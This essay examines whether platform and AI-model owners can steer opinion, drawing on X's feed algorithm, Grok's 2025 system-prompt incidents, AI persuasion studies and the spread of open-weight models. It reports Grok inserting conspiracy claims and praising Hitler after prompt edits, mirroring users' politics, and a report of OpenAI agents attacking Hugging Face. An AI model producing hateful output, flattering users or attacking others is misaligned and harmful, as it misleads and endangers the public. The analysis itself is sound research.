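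Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions on current issues but none in party loyalty or hostility between the parties. In a summary published by the University of St.Gallen, they suggest that opinions on issues are easier to change than political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to shift. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility between the parties, but they targeted only one kind of post, chosen because it was likely to cause hostility. They moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's. X's algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

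These studies provide little evidence about owners' intentions. Gauthier and colleagues measured an algorithm that happened to promote conservative posts, but they could not tell whether anyone had intended this. Piccardi and colleagues did choose a direction and got the result they predicted, though the effect was small. Their method also shows how AI adds to an owner's power. Older ranking systems relied on predicted reactions, so an owner could favour angry posts only indirectly, whereas a language model can select posts by their meaning.

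X has moved in this direction. In the 2025 code, the company's language model, Grok, can label each post as spam, violent or low-quality, and filters can act on those labels. Another label records whether the post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. But they found that X can log how many left- and right-leaning posts each user receives, and that the release doesn't show what happens to those records. An engineer could easily connect the label to a multiplier.

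### Can users, advertisers or regulators stop an owner?

Users can leave, and according to Iyer more than 700,000 moved to Bluesky, a rival to X, in the weeks around the US election of November 2024. X has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU alone, so the number who moved equals less than 2 per cent of its EU users. Departures may even strengthen the owner's hold on those who remain, because people who dislike a service's direction are probably the first to leave.

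Users also have to notice a change before they can object to it. When Musk's posts flooded the feed, there was an uproar, and he promised adjustments within about a day. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, though, 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and they didn't use X significantly more or less. But people who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07 per cent of posts, against 0.52 per cent in the comparison group. The experiment was too small to rule out chance, but if the difference is real, an owner would lose activity by making the feed calmer but not by making it angrier.

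Advertisers have cost Musk more than users have. He said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, and later that year several large companies suspended their campaigns after he endorsed an antisemitic post. These losses hurt the company but did not change who controlled the ranking. Musk owned X privately and had other wealth, so he could bear losses that might force out the head of a listed company. Advertisers were also reacting to things they could see, such as his posts and the content next to their advertisements, and few would learn of a change to the algorithm such as the weight of a reply rising from 3 to 27.

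The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with feeds. Platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU must explain the main factors in their recommendations, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Approved researchers can request internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for selling a checkmark that looked like proof of identity, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned how X ranks posts, and the Act has no rule against favouring a party in itself. A regulator would have to show that the ranking created a serious risk and that the company had failed to reduce it. To do that, it would need the ranking weights and the dates on which they changed.

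The feed without profiling is the most practical of these protections for an individual user. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, it works best for people who choose it before using the algorithm. Someone who switches after several years still follows the accounts the algorithm led them to.

American law protects owners more than users. In 2024 the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts as expression, which the government can rarely restrict. The majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An owner who deliberately promotes his own views may therefore have stronger legal protection than one whose software promotes the same views by accident.

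### What would show predictable steering?

The evidence for an owner's control gets weaker at each step from giving an order to changing users' opinions. Musk could decide on a Sunday night that people should see more of his posts and have it happen by Monday afternoon, but he had no such control over what they thought of him. According to Platformer, engineers thought his reach might have suffered because so many people had blocked or muted him, and the boost prompted further complaints.

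Changes to a feed can also have effects the owner didn't want, partly because the people who write posts adapt. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and other interactions, hoping to encourage conversation between friends and relatives. In documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, the company's own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage. According to the documents, European political parties also told Facebook that they had begun to post more attacks on their opponents, which nobody had ordered them to do.

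A convincing test would therefore begin with a written forecast. Suppose X predicted that a certain change in its algorithm's weights would raise the share of users who name housing as a top political issue from 20 to 23 per cent within two months. X would then make the change in randomly chosen cities and leave the others alone. It would have to assign whole cities or countries rather than individuals, because journalists and politicians adapt their posts only when enough of their readers have the new feed. Surveys taken two months later, and again after X restored the old weights, would show how close the forecast had come.

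One success would not be enough evidence, since the issue might have been rising anyway or might have suited the people who already used X. The company would need to meet its targets for moving different groups in different directions. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the views of Republicans and independents moved while those of Democrats hardly did, so an owner who wanted to make Democrats more conservative might have failed with the same algorithm. Forecasts about music, clothes or slang would matter as much as political ones, because people have fewer fixed loyalties in those areas and TikTok's staff can already choose which videos to boost.

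Companies with feeds constantly test changes on some of their users, so X or TikTok could run such a test fairly easily. Outside researchers would need the company's permission or a regulator's help, and the European Commission fined X partly for withholding data from researchers.

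## Can the maker of a language model steer how culture spreads?

A recommendation algorithm passes on posts people have written, while a language model produces new text from patterns in what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is, in a sense, dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* to argue that large models are successors to print and libraries, not early versions of intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind.

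They also compare models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense more information than anyone could take in. The price of tin summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know about it, and a census category summarizes a household. Both leave out almost everything, as does a model trained on much of the internet. But people can use a model to rework what it condenses, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

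The comparison with print and markets doesn't depend on the claim that these models aren't agents, which is hard to defend now that agents built on them rewrite large programs. An agent that writes a report still passes on what other people wrote, in a form its maker has influenced.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi use the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago to explain why it matters who condenses information. Grain was sorted into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking system was robbing them. A company that influences how a model summarizes a war or a strike has a similar advantage, because many users see only the summary.

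### Data, preferences and prompts

A company first influences a model by choosing the texts it learns from. In June 2025, as Bekavac and Mayer record, Elon Musk asked X's users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He wanted claims that were politically incorrect but, he said, true. This method is slow because training a large model costs so much that companies do it only at long intervals. Other people also try to influence models by publishing text they hope will be used in training.

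Next, human raters score the model's answers, or another model scores them against written principles, and the company trains the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose raters see two answers about a rent freeze, one that gives arguments on both sides and one that opposes it. If their guidelines favour the first, the model will tend towards balance on many questions that nobody rated. Guidelines that favoured the second could affect just as many questions. The developers of Chinese models such as DeepSeek train them to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, although the Knight essay calls this training spotty.

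The system prompt comes last. The software adds these standing instructions to every conversation, and the company can rewrite them without any training.

| Point of control | What the company changes | When it takes effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The texts the model learns from | With the next model | Predicting what the model will pick up |
| Preference training | Which answers score highly | With the next update | Effects on questions nobody rated |
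| System prompt | Standing instructions | At once | Clashes with the training or with other instructions |

In the control-loss model, an instruction to a million people passed through six layers of superiors. A system prompt reaches every conversation word for word with no layers in between, so any loss comes from how the model applies it. The user receives only an answer to her question, so she has no instruction to refuse and may not know that the prompt exists.

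### Grok in May 2025

X users can ask Grok questions in public threads, where other readers also see the answers. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 such exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025, or about 2,000 a day.

According to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to answer unrelated questions with passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had promoted. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites a user's question about a picture of a dog. When users complained that an answer was off-topic, Grok apologised and then returned to "white genocide". Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern the same day, and other journalists confirmed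 it.

xAI said the change broke its rules and restored the old prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It already had a review process, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got round it. In February the company had blamed a former OpenAI employee for an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation.

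In practice, whoever can edit a model controls it. If xAI's account is true, one employee, acting without the owner's permission, briefly had a reach that few ministers have ever had.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt may have contained a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives", which the model then applied to another subject. xAI didn't confirm this, and the evidence for the wording came from Grok's own output.

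### Grok in July 2025

By early July, the published prompt contained an instruction to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reports that users noticed a shift to the right, including an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

Late on 7 July, an update to the code surrounding Grok brought some discarded instructions back into use. Willison (2025) quotes xAI, which blamed three lines. They described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, and asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. In threads that already contained hatred, Grok added more. It praised Hitler, and in one reply it called itself "MechaHitler". According to eWeek, a Turkish court restricted access to Grok's content after Grok was accused of insulting President Erdoğan.

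Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

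The new version, Grok 4, had another fault. When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. In a statement that Willison also quotes, xAI attributed this to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The company changed the prompt again. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026) shows that its edits of 15 July involved a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An owner's opinions can therefore enter a model's answers even when nobody has instructed the model to use them.

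### Does a crude edit show power or its limits?

In both episodes, xAI could change Grok's answers for all users but could not reliably control the result. An edit made overnight had changed what Grok told people everywhere by morning, but an instruction about tone led it to praise Hitler, and xAI had to apologise. The control loss occurred in how Grok applied the instruction, which had reached it unaltered.

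The New York Times ran a more careful test, putting the same 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Keeping the questions the same comes close to isolating the effect of the prompts. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Musk seems to have wanted the answers to move right, so at least 21 moved as he wanted and about 14 moved the other way.

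Musk had more success changing Grok's answer to a single question. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer became low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes.

Farrell and Shalizi tentatively expect models to remain hard to steer with any precision, because nobody fully understands how they condense what they learn. The Grok episodes support this view, but they are only the cases that people noticed. An edit that made a model slightly more favorable to one company would be harder to spot, because it would not surface in replies to unrelated posts. After xAI withdrew the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than before. According to xAI, the prompt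 was still unchanged in April, so The Decoder suspects that the company was also using other methods, such as further training, which published prompts would not reveal.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed considerably between versions tested in February and July 2026, but could not determine whether xAI intended the change. Averages can also hide such a change. On a scale where 5 is neutral and a refusal counts as 5, a model that refuses everyone averages 5, and so does one that gives half its users a 3 and the other half a 7. The newer Grok did something similar on gun control, mirroring the identity a user had shown earlier in the conversation while discussing abortion. A company whose model agrees with everyone may greatly influence its users without moving them in any one direction.

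### Can a model change people's minds?

Controlling what a model says helps steer culture only if people believe what it says. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

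The gains came largely from things a developer controls. Prompting a model to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and prompting it to emphasise facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add only 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

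Researchers also used a simple form of preference training. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies changed people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates for each response. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Developers without the biggest models can therefore also build persuasive systems.

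More persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when the prompt emphasised facts, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and skilled people persuaded others on ten British policy questions. The effects are measured relative to a non-political chat.

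| Persuader | Immediate shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the questions, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so the accuracy of what they were told depended on whoever built and instructed the model.

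Software also saves labour. Holding a 14-minute conversation with each of ten million people in the month before an election would take about 15,600 full-time canvassers. A campaign that used a language model would need computing power and people willing to talk to the model.

But the effect faded. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When the researchers gave people £1 and asked for donations to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, with a new £1, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of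 a small bonus also takes much less commitment than Mann's strikers show, since they lose their wages.

Repeated conversations might sustain the effect. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect lasted until the next, the effect would settle at about 6.7 points just before each conversation and 16.7 just after. But the second conversation may add less than the first, and neither experiment measured this.

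### Uniformity that nobody ordered

A model can also change culture without anyone trying to persuade people. Farrell and colleagues point out that models work best in the situations most common in their training data. Models might therefore make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would.

Suppose 100 people open cafés, each with a different name. If half had instead asked a model that suggests the same five names equally often, ten cafés would share each of those names. Each owner may prefer the suggestion to anything she would have thought of, so nobody has a reason to complain. Spoken language could change in the same way if people picked up words that models use unusually often. To detect this, researchers could compare recordings of unscripted speech from before and after a model's release and check whether those words had spread faster than similar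 words that models rarely use.

Farrell and colleagues leave open whether models will make culture more uniform, since people could also use them to combine perspectives that rarely meet. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political content on Reddit became more ideologically polarised after ChatGPT's release, but more moderate in emotional tone. Tests with earlier, false release dates found no such trend. The study measured what people posted, not what they believed.

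Changes like these are examples of diffused power in Mann's sense. The spread of the café names would become directed if the company noticed the pattern and replaced the five names with ones that suited it. Café owners would see no difference. An outsider could find the uniformity by counting names, but would need the company's records to learn whether anyone had chosen it.

### Directed change across a population

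In the persuasion experiments, people moved towards the position the researchers had chosen. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to talk, so the results don't show that a whole population could be steered this way. If a company persuaded a tenth of a country's adults to have one such conversation, the national average would move by about 1.3 points out of 100 at first, and ten months later it would be only 0.2 points above where it started. The initial shift might matter in a close election if attitudes to a policy carried over into votes, but the remaining 0.2 points would be very hard to detect.

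The evidence from the Grok episodes has the opposite gap. The edits reached everyone who used the chatbot, but the Times measured Grok's answers, not its users' opinions. Comparing Grok's users with other people would not show whether the edits changed their opinions, because people can choose a chatbot that already suits their politics.

A company could test whether it can steer how culture spreads by giving randomly chosen regions different system prompts and surveying people there a year later. Announcing the experiment would be uncomfortable, and people who knew about it might distrust the model's answers. Outside researchers can only test the versions a company still offers, and the Grok 3 examined in the February 2026 audit has already been withdrawn.

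## Does the power stay with the centre or spread to others?

xAI controls Grok's instructions, but any developer with a comparable model can offer people a chatbot with different ones. How much power AI gives to the companies and governments that have it first therefore depends on how long they can keep it to themselves. Mann argued in 1984 that organisations generally lose control of the techniques they invent.

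### From the scribe to the trader

States rule with techniques, such as writing and coinage, that other people find useful too. According to Mann, the state's own agents carry many of these techniques into private life, as emperors' officials did when they became local notables.

His main example is literacy. Writing in Mesopotamia began within the state in the fourth millennium BC. Scribes at city temple storehouses drew signs for things and words to record who owned what and what they owed the community. These records tied the surrounding countryside more closely to the storehouse. The script later became simpler as signs came to stand for syllables, but it still had several hundred signs, and few people outside the bureaucracy could write. The Akkadian empire and its successors, in the third and second millennia BC, relied on writing to keep their justice and communications consistent.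 In this period literacy supported despotic rulers, apparently in alliance with property owners.

Around 1000 BC, alphabets and parchment became common. The Phoenician alphabet had only 22 letters, so a trader could learn to keep his own accounts and write to a partner in another port without hiring a scribe. The pioneers were now peasant traders, village priests, and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks, who lived in loose federations of small states. Mann thinks that from then on such groups rivalled the despotic empires. He writes that literacy "started by bolstering despotism" and later undermined it.

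The empires survived the alphabet, though. Assyria was at its largest about three centuries later. Assyria and the later Persian Empire used Aramaic, the language and alphabet of one of those trading peoples, in their administration, and so regained an improved version of a technique that earlier states had lost. Literacy clearly helped both the empires and the trading peoples, and Mann doesn't measure which gained more.

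Coins began as state property and then became private wealth that the state could no longer see. Statistics passed from the state to big corporations. Techniques also move from private hands to the state. For example, accounting methods developed in Western firms ended up supporting Soviet despotism.

Mann describes a cycle in which a state centralises and its new resources gradually pass into private hands. Sometimes society then collapses, and sometimes people develop the techniques further, which gives a later state something new to centralise.

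Mann was unsure whether this cycle had survived industrialisation. He asked whether a state that gained control of all the usually separate institutions, including firms, churches and charities, could "keep what it acquires". The Soviet Union came closest to doing so, because even rival factions had to fight inside its central bodies. Mann thought that settling the question might take a longer historical perspective than his generation had.

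Seven years later the Soviet Union dissolved, and many managers and officials came to own enterprises they had run for the state. This looks very much like the old cycle. But the state had kept control for about seventy years, and may have lost it for reasons that wouldn't apply to a richer or better-run state.

### How far behind are the copies?

Companies and universities, rather than states, developed today's AI. It can spread when their employees leave, as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, although that created another large AI company. It reaches far more people through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

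Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag by finding the earlier closed model that each one matches in tests and counting the time between their releases. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

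Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. The stronger of them, GLM-5.2, came out in June. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

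CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed about GLM-5.2's hacking but rated its overall ability as similar to that of a model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) give newer estimates. The table also includes an earlier figure from Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

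| Estimate | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best model |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's estimate fell from a range of six to ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly between October and May. The tests also differ, and lags tend to look longer when developers can't see the questions in advance.

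All of these estimates show which older model an open-weight model has caught up with, but not when one will catch up with today's best model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The Decoder reports that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint test by AISI and CAISI.

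Even so, months are very short compared with the roughly two thousand years between the first writing in Mesopotamia and the spread of the alphabet.

A lag of a few months matters a great deal in a contest between a hacker and a defender, where the better model may win each time. It matters much less for drafting contracts, since a model that does this well enough will still do so after a better one appears. The analyst firm RedMonk makes a similar point, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese news report. RedMonk thinks closed models became good enough for serious work in November 2025, and open-weight ones between April and July 2026. It also cites a finding that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. Businesses that use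 such a service are probably the most willing to switch models, so the share elsewhere may be much lower.

### Could the leak stop?

A trader who had learned the alphabet could teach it to his children without anyone supplying him with new letters. People who download a model can copy and adapt it, but very few can afford to train its successor, so they depend on a handful of companies continuing to release models for free.

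Some of these companies have become less open. @IT reports that Meta, which used to publish its models' parameters, made its newer Muse Spark closed. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi, tightened its licence terms, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model. Publication has also slowed. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1.

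Governments also influence which models spread. China supports its open-weight developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, to help it become the leader in AI by 2030. This makes users elsewhere less dependent on American companies but more dependent on Chinese ones. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 organisations soon signed a letter against restricting open models.

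If every company stopped publishing its models, the lag would grow from four months to sixteen after a year, but nobody could take back the models already in circulation. AISI notes that a developer who releases a model's parameters permanently loses the ability to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Safeguards built into the model are often easy to remove. Because released models can't be withdrawn, the spread of dangerous abilities is irreversible, and no owner can switch off the model a small group relies on.

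Hugging Face found an open-weight model useful when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. It asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, @IT reports. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

### Who has the computing power?

Ownership of the chips that run AI has become more concentrated while models have spread. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data don't cover every owner. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Demand for computing power to run models seems to be growing much faster than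 supply, and in a shortage the owners of the chips decide who gets to use them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the main developers use. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A small organisation with a server of eight H100s could run many of the same kinds of software, but with less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the capacity.

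The developers are not in full control either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from cloud companies. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks used a combined total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the world total a few months later, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million.

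Many people who run open-weight models will rent computing power from the same cloud companies. They can avoid this by using their own machines, but the largest models, including Kimi K3, are too big for that. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the best models. Someone who doesn't want to depend on a cloud company may have to accept a lag of up to a year instead of four months.

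### What does a similar model give a smaller actor?

For some purposes, a similar model gives nearly the same power. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so a hacker with $1,000 could try about 20 times, and needs only one success. Epoch AI reports that a newer version, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This gives a few people the power to harm others at a distance, though not to govern them.

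Computing costs need not stop a small group from using AI for its own members. The GLM-5.2 price works out at about 46 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). At that price, a trade union with 10,000 members could give each of them 100,000 tokens a day for about $460 a day in total.

The union would still lack most of what makes a large company or a state powerful. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and someone who downloads one of its models doesn't get its records of what those people ask. A landlord with a copy of RealPage's software would not have competitors' private rent data. If X published its ranking model, a rival could copy it but would have few posts to rank and few people to show them to. A taxpayer with the same model as the tax office still couldn't look at other people's bank records or order anyone to pay.

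AI can usefully help people contest an authority's decisions without giving them more say in the next ones. Literacy did the same for a trader dealing with a literate empire, who could read his tax demand and check the scribe's sum but couldn't send out demands of his own. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a claimant with a good model might have noticed within minutes that the agency had averaged her income wrongly, and had a letter of complaint ready soon after. The agency could still have gone on sending notices until a court or minister stopped it.

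Mann's traders had ships, markets and governments of their own, so they did more than contest decisions. Literacy helped them run institutions that the empires didn't control. AI should likewise be most helpful to people who already have some way to act together or leave, such as drivers who log off at the same time or sellers who have customers on their own websites. A courier who can do neither might get little from a downloaded model except better advice.

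### What evidence would decide it?

The lag of open-weight models can't show on its own whether power is spreading, because models can spread while other forms of power concentrate. If the lag stays at a few months and the five largest owners' share of computing power keeps rising, owning a model will matter less than owning the machines. Researchers could track the lag separately for models that run on people's own computers, and find out who owns the machines businesses use to run larger ones. A widening lag among models that run on home computers would be a sign of growing dependence, even if the best open-weight models kept up.

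More direct evidence would come from what people achieve with the models. When a strong open-weight model appears, researchers could check whether benefit claimants and tenants who use it win more disputes than before, and compare them with people who don't. They would also have to check whether the agency or landlord had adopted a similar model, since that could cancel the claimants' or tenants' gains. Power would also be spreading in a way that matters to the centre if new companies could build on free models and take customers from Amazon or OpenAI.

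If OpenAI kept its billion users at the same prices after two years in which anyone could download a model as good as ChatGPT, the model would not be the main source of its power, and publishing more models would do little to reduce that power. If most of its users left, or OpenAI had to cut its prices to keep them, Mann's argument would have held for AI as it did for the alphabet.
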